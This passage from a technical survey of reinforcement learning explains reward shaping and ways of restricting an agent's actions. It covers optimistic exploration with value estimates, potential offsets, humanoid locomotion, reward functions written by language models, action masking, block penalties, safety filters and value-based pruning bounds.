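A heuristic can help without being accurate, as an experiment on a chain of ten states shows. A small reward lies just to the left of the start, while the better route goes right and begins with a loss. With half the usual discount factor (λ = 0.5) and no heuristic, an agent takes the nearby reward. The experiment then tested two heuristics, the value function of this short-sighted policy and that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the chain in the same pattern as V*. At λ = 0.5, the agent found the best policy when its heuristic was the random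 policy's values, but not when it was the short-sighted policy's values.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same trade-off in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Westenbroek and colleagues trained controllers directly on hardware with a discount factor of 0. In their main example, a cart balancing a pole, the shaping reward came from a value function computed in simulation. When the value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

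### Fewer states worth exploring

An agent with no prior knowledge must, in the worst case, visit every state, because any of them could contain the reward. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) show how an adviser's estimate can remove many states from the search. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is somewhere on the right. A good estimate lets the agent ignore the left half, which it would otherwise explore.

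UCBVI-Shaped modifies an existing algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI). UCBVI takes the rewards as given and learns the transitions by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It then plans with the resulting model. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to the reward of every action, which shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The bonus makes the estimates optimistic, so an action looks attractive either because it is good or because the agent has rarely tried it, and the algorithm learns something by choosing it in both cases.

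The adviser supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value and a factor β ≥ 1 such that, in every state,

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The estimate Ṽ may be too low, as long as β times Ṽ is at least the true value. If β = 2, for example, Ṽ may be as low as half the true value.

UCBVI-Shaped uses this information in two places. Ordinary UCBVI has no idea how large the values might be, so it assumes the largest possible total, which is H for an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Its bonus is roughly proportional to H/√n for an action it has tried n times. UCBVI-Shaped replaces H by βṼ, which may be much smaller, so the bonus fades sooner. The algorithm also clips its value estimates:

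V̂(s) = min(max over a of Q̂(s,a), βṼ(s))

Clipping cannot push an estimate below the true value, because βṼ is never less than V*. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimates stay optimistic. If the adviser sets β too low, clipping can push an estimate below the true value, and the algorithm may discard the best route.

Clipping removes states from the search. For example, an agent might reach a junction where going right leads to a reward of 1, and a one-way door on the left leads to 50 rooms with a best reward of 0.2. The adviser scores the first of these rooms at 0.2 and sets β = 2, so the algorithm never values that room above 0.4. The estimate for going left is at most 0.4 plus the bonus for trying the door. Once that bonus falls below 0.6, the estimate for going left is lower than the optimistic estimate for going right, which is at least 1. The agent stops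 using the door and never has to explore the other 49 rooms. With β = 6, the cap would be 1.2, and the agent could not rule the rooms out this way.

The gap of 0.6 is the margin Δ by which the adviser's cap shows an action to be worse than the best one. The number of tries needed to reject the action grows in proportion to β²Ṽ²_max/Δ², where Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ, so a narrow margin takes longer to settle. The regret after N episodes has, with high probability, an upper bound proportional to

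HβṼ_max √(S′AN·L) + β²Ṽ²_max √(HB)·L·min(√(SA)/Δ, βṼ_max√(HB)/Δ²)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and L stands for logarithmic factors. S′ counts the states that the agent can reach without taking a rejected action, and B counts the rejected actions that lead out of that region, such as the door. The bound holds for the Δ that makes it smallest.

The first term bounds the reward lost while learning in the region that remains, and it grows with √N. The second bounds the reward lost while discovering which actions to reject. It grows only logarithmically with N, so the first term eventually dominates. In the maze example, removing half the states multiplies the first term by √½, a reduction of 29 per cent. Removing 99 states in every 100 would cut it to a tenth. The better bonus can reduce it by more. The factor in front of the square root is H² in the version of UCBVI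 that Gupta and colleagues use for comparison, and HβṼ_max here. For 100-step episodes with a best total reward of 1, Ṽ_max = 1 and β = 1.5, the factor falls from 10,000 to 150. These are upper bounds, so the reduction in a real run may be much smaller.

UCBVI-Shaped never adds Ṽ to the reward. The result therefore shows what an agent can gain from the knowledge in a shaping reward, but not that an ordinary learner gains the same from receiving that reward. The mechanism is closer to action pruning, since the agent benefits from giving up on actions and the states they lead to. But UCBVI-Shaped may have to try a poor action many times before rejecting it, whereas a pruned action never takes effect.

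Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor that had the goal at one end and many useless states at the other. They made Ṽ by multiplying the true V* in each state by a random factor. The full algorithm generally had the lowest regret, followed by a version with clipping alone, so clipping contributed more than the scaled bonus. The gain was large in the double corridor but much smaller in the single one, which had no useless end to rule out.

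Moderate errors in Ṽ made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning. Errors had more effect in corridors than in the open grid, because the agent can go around an underestimated state in an open grid but not when that state is on the only route to the goal. When the algorithm had to find β by trying several candidates during learning, it did about as well as when it was given β, except when β was large. All of these estimates were the correct values with noise added. The experiments did not cover more systematic errors, such as those a person might make by overrating a whole wing of the maze.

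### The offset and scale of a potential

Two potentials that rank all states in the same order can still produce very different learning speeds. For example, adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the reward of each step between such states by (1 − γ)c, since it adds γc for the state the agent enters and subtracts c for the one it leaves. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters through a Q-learner's first updates. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first new estimate for a move is its total reward plus γQ₀, so the move's Q-value rises if the reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. A greedy agent repeats moves whose Q-values rise and avoids those whose Q-values fall. Shaping therefore guides the agent from the start only if good moves earn more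 than this threshold and bad moves earn less.

Even a perfect potential can fail this test. Suppose Φ = V* in the corridor and every Q-value starts at −1, so the threshold is −0.1. Bumping into the wall in cell 0 earns −0.073, which is above the threshold. With a learning rate of 1, this raises the entry for "left" to −0.973, so the agent repeats the move, and the entry climbs until it settles at −0.73. If a random move then takes the agent right, the entry for "right" rises only to −0.9, so the agent still prefers the wall until its estimates further along the corridor improve. If every Q-value starts at 1 instead, the threshold is 0.1 and all the ordinary moves, including the correct ones, fall below it, so the agent has to try everything.

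The adviser can correct the mismatch by choosing c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀, where r is the task's usual reward per step. In the example with Q₀ = −1, this gives c = 1. The bump then earns −0.173, below the threshold, and a correct step earns −0.1, exactly equal to it. Changing the starting Q-values would also work, but that is difficult with a neural network.

Müller and Kudenko first tested this in a grid where the potential measured closeness to the goal and the only reward came at the end. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with several offsets. For each starting value, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching offset. They then gave the agent −1 for every step. With the matching offset, the agent either learned very quickly or did not learn at all within the limit. With γ = 0.95, that offset makes the potentials about −20. The potential must be zero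 wherever an episode ends, so the agent gets about 20 in extra reward for ending an episode anywhere. Some agents kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also warn that potential-based shaping becomes biased when practitioners impose time limits to save computation.

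The offset also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of -1. The potential was the car's speed. Only two of the offsets tested led to reliable solutions, and the better one cancelled the penalty by adding 1 to each ordinary step. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, and performance was close to zero with offsets that raised this reward. The agent learned faster than it did without shaping when the potential had no offset or one that lowered the reward.

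The scale of a potential can also cause trouble. Suppose Φ is the cell number in the corridor and all Q-values start at 0. Finishing from cell 3 earns 1 − 3 = −2, while stepping back earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. Finishing is still better in the long run, since wandering forever totals −3, but the agent at first favors turning back. Müller and Kudenko show that with these starting values the potential has to stay between 0 and the goal's reward.

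Discounting can also turn the reward for a small improvement into a penalty. With γ = 0.9, a step that raises the potential from 0.9 to 0.95 receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.9 = −0.045. Müller and Kudenko address this by making the potential grow exponentially. With a matching offset, whether a step is rewarded or penalized then depends on how much progress it makes, not on the level it starts from.

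### Potential-based and direct shaping on a running robot

Grid worlds make it easy to find a good potential. Jeon and colleagues compared forms of shaping on a harder problem, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, to teach a simulated humanoid robot to run by controlling ten leg joints. The basic reward was for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky movements, high torque and falls. Three shaping terms encouraged the robot to stay upright, keep its body 0.6 metres above the ground, and hold its legs straight and symmetrical. The direct version gave the robot a bonus at every step for being in a good posture, while the potential-based version rewarded it for improving its posture.

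Ten robots trained with direct shaping, ten with potential-based shaping, and ten with the basic reward alone. All were scored on the basic reward, and the three groups reached similar performance. Robots with potential-based shaping learned only slightly faster and finished slightly better, but their results were more consistent, with a variance of 0.95, against 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. Robots trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this fault, which the average scores hardly showed.

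Direct and potential-based shaping differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping worked across most of this range. With heavy direct shaping, the robot maintained its posture at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner has to lean. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping held the robot's body at 0.596 metres, close to the adviser's target, while potential-based shaping let it settle at 0.639. The main benefit of potential-based shaping here was that it needed less tuning.

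This version did not keep the theorem's guarantee. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made learning unstable, so they used γ = 1 in the shaping formula and 0.99 for the agent. A robot that makes 100 decisions a second improves its posture very little with each one, and discounting easily turns such small gains into penalties. Leaving γ out brings back the extra reward described earlier, here one per cent of the potential at every step. That may be worth accepting for stable training, but the robot's success is then not evidence for the exact formula.

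### Rewards written by language models

Engineers now often ask a language model to write the shaping reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models write a reward function as a short program from a description of the task, then trained PPO agents with it. The rewards did not have to be potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Most of the tasks were small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection, in which the agent sees only part of the grid and the environment rewards it only for finishing. In DoorKey, for example, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

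The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the first drafts and the revisions.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
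| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Shaping made the larger DoorKey task learnable. Without it, agents succeeded only 4.7 per cent of the time, even after 50 per cent more episodes. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which needs no knowledge of the task, also failed. But the first drafts varied widely in quality. Wang and colleagues trained agents on this task with every combination of five drafts and five random seeds, and attributed about 96 per cent of the variation in success to the choice of draft.

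They describe two common faults but do not count how often each occurred. In reward flooding, small bonuses for routine actions add up to more than the reward for finishing. One machine-written program gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles, as in the bicycle problem, and finished only about 5 per cent of its episodes. In other cases the model made errors about the environment, such as confusing the code for "turn left" with a compass direction. Bonuses too small to matter were rarer.

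The researchers trained an agent with each draft program for 500 episodes, then ran automatic checks, one of which flagged a high shaped reward combined with a success rate below 20 per cent. The model was then given its program, the results, the warnings and a general list of common faults, and revised the program up to three times. When it was given only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6 per cent on the larger DoorKey task and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. When it was also given the general list, but no diagnosis of its own program, success was 87.6 per cent and 70.7 per cent respectively.

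Much of the gain therefore came from telling the model which mistakes to avoid, which a better first prompt can also do. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a first prompt that included a full description of the environment and the list of faults. First drafts for the larger DoorKey task then reached 79.2 per cent with Haiku, 91.1 with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Further revision showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of the six comparisons, which covered these three models on two tasks.

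### Where shaping gave little or nothing

Shaping adds nothing when the agent already learns well without it, as in the small DoorKey task, and a poor draft of the shaping reward can make learning worse. At the other extreme, no form of shaping got agents past 1 per cent in BlockedUnlockPickup, where they have to move a ball out of the way before using a key and picking up a box. A reward for picking up the key cannot help an agent that almost never gets that far, and 3,000 training episodes may have been too few.

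In FourRooms, the agent searches connected rooms for a goal, with no keys or doors to mark progress. All three kinds of shaping, including the rewards that people had written, did worse than no shaping. The results for LavaGap were similar, but they varied so much between runs that the difference between no shaping and the revised rewards may be due to chance.

Shaping also did little for two simulated robots that already earned a reward for moving forward at every step. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents without shaping scored 453 after 1,000 episodes, and the language model's first drafts raised this only to 485. With a total budget of 1,600 episodes, agents scored 882 without shaping and 525 with revised rewards. The agent needed more training, and the trial runs for revising the reward used up part of the budget. The automatic checks made this worse. These tasks have no definition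 of success, so the success rate was always zero and the program warned of reward hacking every time. The language model then removed useful parts of the reward. Switching off the faulty check stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve the results.

A shaping reward that changes during training can cause problems. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained groups of agents to find paths through a grid, using a shaping reward that a program learned from the agents' own attempts. This generally sped up learning, but when the agents explored too little, they fell into repetitive cycles, and the learned reward reinforced those cycles. More exploration reduced the problem. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers have not yet worked out how the speed at which a shaping reward changes relates to how stably the agent learns.

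Finding a good shaping reward can also take as much experience as the reward saves. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues note in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that an adviser usually has to test several heuristics and scales before one works, and each test uses experience. If tuning takes five full training runs and the final reward halves the learning time, a single agent would have learned sooner without shaping. Tuning is worthwhile when the adviser can reuse the reward for many agents or similar tasks, or can tune it in a simulator where experience is easy to collect.

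## How to restrict actions without losing the best one

A shaping reward can discourage a bad action, but the agent can still take it. An adviser who is confident that an action is wrong can rule it out instead. But the adviser may forbid the action the agent needs, or enforce a sensible ban in a way that rewards the agent for breaking it.

There are four common ways to enforce a restriction, and they require different access to the agent.

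| Method | When the agent favours a forbidden action | What the adviser must control |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | The agent cannot choose it | The agent's choice rule and its learning updates |
| Block with penalty | The agent stays in the same state and receives a bad reward | The actions, states and rewards that pass between agent and environment |
| Substitution | A safe action takes its place | The action on its way to the environment |
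| Ending the episode | The attempt stops, usually with a bad final reward | The final reward and the signal that ends an episode |

Only the mask requires changes inside the agent. It also requires the most knowledge, because the program needs the full set of allowed actions before the agent chooses. For the other methods, the program only needs to know whether the agent's proposed action is allowed, although substitution also requires a safe replacement.

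### Masking an action inside the policy

Masks are common in strategy games, where most actions are illegal at any given moment. Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, including purchases the player cannot currently afford. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) use a one-step task to explain how a mask affects learning. The agent has four actions, and each gives a reward of 1. The policy assigns every action a logit of 1, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.25.

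Suppose the agent draws the first action. REINFORCE then changes the logits in proportion to the return, which is 1, times the derivative of the log-probability of the drawn action. That derivative is 1 − π(a) for the drawn action's own logit and −π(b) for the logit of any other action b. The gradient is

[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]

Now suppose the adviser forbids the third action. The program replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying softmax. The third action's probability falls to practically zero and the others rise to one third. If the agent draws the first action again, the gradient is

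[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

The third entry is zero because the program has overwritten that logit with a constant, so the original logit no longer affects the agent's choice.

This is still a valid policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable in the policy's parameters. Masking keeps them differentiable because, in any one state, it either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. The second gradient therefore improves the masked policy, which is the one the agent actually uses.

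A programmer can easily get this wrong by drawing the action from the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In their example all actions are equally good, so the average update should be zero, as it is with the correct gradient. Naive masking instead gives an average of [0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08] over the three allowed actions, so the agent keeps lowering the logit of the masked action, which it never tries. If every reward were −1, it would keep raising that logit. When the allowed actions have unequal probabilities, positive returns also raise the logits of the more likely ones more, whether or not they are better.

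A Q-learner needs to apply the mask when it updates its values as well as when it chooses actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learning target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), should maximize over allowed actions only. Suppose every step in the five-cell corridor costs 1, the goal pays nothing extra, and the program masks "down" in cells 1 to 3. The masked entries keep their starting value of 0, while left and right have negative values, so a maximum over all three actions always picks the 0. Moving left or right from cell 2 then appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and the agent cannot tell which direction leads to the goal. If the program leaves "down" out of the maximum, the values in cell 2 settle at −1.9 for right and −3.44 for left.

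### How bad the penalty for a blocked action must be

An adviser who cannot change the agent can block actions from outside. In the version that Abel and colleagues propose, a program withholds the forbidden action, returns the same state to the agent with a bad reward, and requests another action. The agent receives no sign of the intervention, so it treats the blocked action like any other that leaves the state unchanged and brings a bad reward.

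How much it costs matters, because the agent can choose a blocked action again and again. If the reward for a blocked attempt is p, staying blocked forever is worth

p + γp + γ²p + … = p / (1 − γ)

The agent is better off leaving only if this is less than V*(s), the value of acting optimally from that state. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

p < (1 − γ)V*(s)

The same condition rules out a single blocked attempt followed by optimal play, which is worth p + γV*(s).

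In the corridor where each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is three steps from cell 1, so V*(1) = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The penalty for a blocked action in cell 1 must be below −0.271 to make staying blocked forever worse than walking to the goal. If the adviser sets it at −0.01, staying blocked forever has a value of −0.01/0.1 = −0.1. An optimal agent then walks to cell 1 and tries to step into the lava forever, because the penalty for a real step is a hundred times larger than for a blocked one.

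With the corridor's original rewards, by contrast, V*(1) is 0.81 and the threshold is +0.081. Even a penalty of 0 is enough in this case, because wasting time delays the prize.

The condition has to hold in every state where the program blocks an action. An adviser can meet it without knowing V*. If every step on the best route has a reward of at least −c, then V*(s) is at least −c/(1 − γ), and any penalty below −c is sufficient. In the example, a penalty of −2 is enough.

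In Taxi, a grid task in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, Abel and colleagues' program blocked attempts to drop the passenger anywhere else and gave the agent a penalty of −0.01 for each one. The penalty was evidently large enough for that task, since pruning raised the agents' total reward. In a task where ordinary steps carry larger penalties, the same value could produce an agent that only attempts blocked actions.

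### Ending the episode

The program can also end the episode with a final reward, r_e, when the agent chooses a forbidden action. The agent receives nothing afterwards, so the condition becomes r_e < V*(s). In cell 1 of the corridor with step costs, r_e has to be below −2.71, which is ten times the threshold for a block at γ = 0.9, because the agent receives it only once. If r_e were 0, the forbidden action would be the best choice there.

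*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for deterministic tasks of fixed length. If the termination reward r_e is low enough, the best policy in the task with early termination is also the best policy that respects the constraint in the original task. If every ordinary step earns a positive reward, r_e can be 0, because ending the episode early already forfeits the rewards from the remaining steps.

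Sun and colleagues end the episode after the agent has violated the constraint, which is harmless in a simulator but does not protect a real robot. To prevent the harm, the program has to block the action and then end the episode.

Ending episodes early also limits what the agent sees, which Sun and colleagues regard as the method's main difficulty. If each attempted fall ends the episode, an agent moving randomly through the corridor reaches the goal no more often than an unguided one. If the program instead blocks the fall and lets the episode continue, the same agent always reaches the goal eventually.

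### Substituting a safe action

Blocking an action works only if the environment pauses while the agent chooses again. A car keeps moving when a program blocks a steering command, so the program has to supply another one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Replacement uses a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller, which may be a person. Projection uses the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

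Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a safety filter need not lower the performance an agent can reach, though engineers have often assumed that it does. They define the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop in time is outside this set, even though it has not yet crashed. Their ideal filter changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the set.

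The proof shows that the best return with the filter equals the best return among safe policies. The filter turns any policy the agent proposes into a safe one, so filtering cannot produce a higher return than the best safe policy. It leaves safe policies unchanged, so the agent can still achieve that return. Because the filter is a fixed rule, the agent still faces an ordinary MDP, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter in place.

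The theorem requires that episodes start inside the safe set, that the environment and the filter do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. A filter that is too cautious may remove the best safe policy. The filter must also stay in place after training, even if the agent no longer explores. Suppose it replaces "down" with "right" in cells 1 to 3 of the corridor. The two choices then have identical results, so the agent may settle on "down" and reach the goal every time. Without the filter, the same policy would move the agent into the lava.

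Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or an obstacle in one task, and drive around a circle without hitting a wall in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked whether a fallback controller could then bring the car to a safe stop. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. The resulting policies performed as well as or better than those of two comparison methods, one of which ended the episode after each violation.

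### Whether to credit the proposed or the executed action

When a filter substitutes an action, the agent proposes one action and the environment receives another. Suppose the filter turns "down" into "right" in cell 2 of the original corridor. A Q-learner that credits the proposed action moves Q(2, down) towards 0.9, which is the correct value of proposing "down" while the filter is active but dangerously wrong without it. If the learner credits the executed action instead, it updates Q(2, right), which is correct with or without the filter. Q(2, down) then keeps its starting value, so the program has to leave that entry out of the learning target, as it would with a mask.

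Which action to credit also depends on the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some learning algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid the changes that reduce their reward. Krasowski and colleagues recommend crediting the proposed action for on-policy algorithms, which learn from the choices of their current policy. Q-learning and other off-policy algorithms can learn from actions they did not choose, so the executed action may suit them better. However, crediting the executed action requires the program to rewrite the agent's record of what it did, while crediting the proposed action requires no access to the agent.

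Continuous actions such as steering angles bring a further problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose steering commands range from −1 to 1, only commands up to 0.5 are safe, and the best command is 0.3. Projection turns every proposal above 0.5 into 0.5. Proposing 0.9 gets the same result as proposing 0.8, so an accurate value function is flat between them. A deterministic policy that proposes 0.9 and improves by following the slope of the value function therefore stays at 0.9.

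An engineer can instead build the projection into the policy and compute gradients through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, even the updates are identical. But the aliasing remains. If the policy proposes 0.9 and the projection reduces it to 0.5, a small change in the proposal still leaves the executed command at 0.5, so the derivative of the command with respect to the proposal is zero. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment.

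The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action u and the safe action u_safe, such as w(u − u_safe)², where w is a weight the engineer chooses. In the steering example, the penalty is 0.16w for proposing 0.9 and 0.09w for proposing 0.8, so moving towards the safe range reduces it. If the projection is inside the policy, the penalty must go into the policy's training loss, because a penalty in the reward does not restore the missing derivative.

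The penalty does not change which executed behaviour is best, because an agent that directly proposes the best safe action is not penalised, and no other policy can gain from a penalty. But if a policy has built-in randomness and the best action is exactly at the safety limit, some of its proposals land beyond the limit, and the penalty pushes the policy away from the best action.

### Masks for continuous actions

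A program cannot set the probability of each forbidden action to zero when infinitely many actions are forbidden. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) develops three masks for this case. All three need the allowed actions to form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed.

The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions until it fits inside the allowed set. It moves each proposed action a along a straight line towards the centre c of the allowed set:

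a_allowed = c + (d_allowed / d_full)(a − c)

Here d_allowed and d_full are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the allowed set and the full range. If commands range from −1 to 1 and the allowed ones from −0.2 to 0.6, the centre is 0.2. A proposal of 1 becomes 0.6, and a proposal of 0.6 becomes 0.4. Different proposals lead to different actions, so there is no aliasing, but the mask also changes proposals that were already allowed. The policy gradient keeps its usual form because the rescaling does not depend on the policy's parameters. The engineer can therefore place this mask either inside or outside the policy.

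The generator mask represents the allowed set as a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors, each with a weight between −1 and 1. The agent chooses the weights, and any choice in that range gives an allowed action. This needs little computation but can increase how many numbers the agent must choose. For a simulated walker with six action dimensions, Stolz and colleagues needed 36 vectors to approximate a limit on total power, so the policy had to output 36 numbers instead of six.

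The distributional mask is closest to the discrete version. It sets the probability density outside the allowed set to zero and scales up the rest. The exact gradient includes a term for this scaling, which Stolz and colleagues left out because they could not compute it for the sets they used. Naive masking makes the same error, and they suggest it may be why the method learned slightly worse. Drawing actions from the truncated distribution was also slow. On the walker, it would have made computation about 170 times slower than with no mask, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask.

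Requiring the set of allowed actions to be convex can exclude the best one. A driver approaching an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or the right, but the average of those two steering commands leads straight into it. A safe convex set can therefore include only one of the routes, and the adviser has to choose it before the agent has learned which is better. Stolz and colleagues list such separated sets as a limitation of their method. Simpler shapes exclude even more actions. In their two-dimensional quadrotor task, the safe settings of the two thrusts depend on each other, and a program limited to a separate interval for each thrust often found no suitable set.

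### Pruning with an imperfect estimate

Enforcing restrictions correctly does not help if the adviser forbids the wrong actions. In principle, removing actions that are strictly worse than the best one is harmless. *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) explains that the optimal values of the remaining actions do not change and that Q-learning still converges to them. But an adviser rarely knows exactly which actions are worse than the best one.

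Abel and colleagues give a rule for an adviser with an approximate value function, Q_H, whose error is at most β for every state and action:

|Q_H(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| ≤ β

The rule keeps an action if its estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate in that state, and prunes it otherwise.

This never removes an optimal action. Let a* be an optimal action and â the one with the highest estimate. Then

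Q_H(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a*) − β ≥ Q*(s,â) − β ≥ Q_H(s,â) − 2β

The first and last steps follow from the error limit, and the middle step holds because no action is better than a*. A narrower margin could remove the best action. If two actions are almost equally good, the adviser may underrate the better one by β and overrate the other by β, which puts their estimates nearly 2β apart.

The rule also limits how bad a remaining action can be. For any action a that it keeps,

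Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_H(s,a) − β ≥ Q_H(s,â) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s,a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 4β

So the rule prunes every action that is more than 4β worse than the best. In the original corridor, stepping into the lava is at least 200.8 worse than going right, so an adviser whose estimates are off by as much as 50 can prune every step into the lava without risking the best move. Pruning "left" requires much more accurate estimates. In cell 2, "left" is only 0.171 worse than "right", so the adviser's error must be below 0.043 to guarantee that the rule removes it.

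The adviser also has to know β. Suppose they believe β is 0.05, but they rate "right" in cell 2 at 0.6, which is 0.3 too low, and rate "left" correctly at 0.729. The estimates differ by more than 0.1, so the rule prunes "right" and the agent can never reach the goal.

Abel and colleagues then make a stronger statement, that the value of the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below optimal. This does not follow from the proof. The limit of 4β applies to one action followed by optimal play, but an agent may make a similar mistake at every step. The correct bound, which their paper does not give, takes two steps to derive. If a policy π takes action a in state s, its loss there is

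V*(s) − V^π(s) = [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] + γE[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)]

The first bracket is the loss from this action, which is at most 4β. The second is the loss from the next state onwards, and it splits in the same way. The total is therefore at most

4β + γ4β + γ²4β + … = 4β / (1 − γ)

A task with a single state shows that the loss can be this large. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.8. The task never ends, and γ = 0.9. Always taking the better action is worth 10. Taking the worse one once and the better one afterwards is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, so the gap for one step is 0.2. Suppose β = 0.05 and the adviser estimates these two values as 9.95 and 9.85. The estimates differ by 2β, so the rule keeps both actions. An agent that always takes the worse one gets a total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. It loses 2, which equals 4β/(1 − γ), but the published bound is only 0.2. At γ = 0.99 the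 correct bound rises to 400β.

The corrected bound assumes that the agent carries out one of the remaining actions at every step, as it does with a mask. An agent that keeps choosing a blocked action makes no progress and can lose more than the bound allows.

A single β can keep actions that could safely be pruned if the adviser knows some action values more precisely than others. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) uses a more general rule, which drops an action only if an upper bound on its value is below a lower bound on the value of the state. If the error is β for every action, this becomes the 2β rule. Suppose an adviser knows the values of "left" and "right" in cell 2 to within 0.01, but the value of "down" only to within 50. The 2β rule has to use β = 50, so it keeps "left". With separate bounds, "left" is worth at most 0.739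 and "right" at least 0.89, so the adviser can prune both "left" and "down".

### Masks derived from symbolic rules

Some restrictions need no value estimates. For example, an agent without a key cannot unlock a door, whatever the door leads to. An adviser can write these preconditions as logical rules, and a program can use the rules to work out which actions are allowed in each state.

Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, compared three ways to apply the same rules. The rules covered actions that change the world, such as picking up a key, and left movement to the agent. One version applied the rules only after training, another applied them both during and after training, and a third trained a network to imitate them. If the rules are correct, the first two guarantee that the agent never carries out an action whose preconditions fail.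 The third gives no guarantee because the network may imitate the rules imperfectly.

They tested this in a maze where the agent has to open a box to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a ball. After 10 million steps, agents without rules succeeded in 88.8 per cent of episodes. The success rate was 90.0 per cent with rules added after training, 93.8 per cent with the imitating network and 98.2 per cent with rules applied throughout. Only the last improvement is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

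In the first two versions, these rules not only pruned actions but also let the program carry one out automatically once its preconditions held, and those preconditions could include progress through the task. The rules therefore encoded when an action was useful as well as when it was possible, so the improvement cannot be credited to the restriction alone. Unlike a mask, automatic execution may also trigger an action as soon as it is possible, even when the best policy would wait.

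Rules about keys and doors only work if the program can locate those objects. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) addresses tasks where the agent receives only an image. In its Sudoku example, an agent may write a 1 in the top left square only if neither the square to its right nor the one below contains a 1. A neural network estimates which numbers are on the board, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to any arrangement that breaks the rules of the domain, such as one with two numbers in the same square. The program then takes the most likely arrangement, masks every action whose precondition fails, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions.

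The network learns from labels for whether each step broke a constraint, so nobody has to describe every image. But some of those labels come from violations the agent commits during training, so the method is unsuitable where even one violation is unacceptable. The mask also treats the network's most likely reading of an image as certain. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the program can forbid the correct move even though every rule is right.

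## When restricting actions speeds up learning, and how a penalty compares

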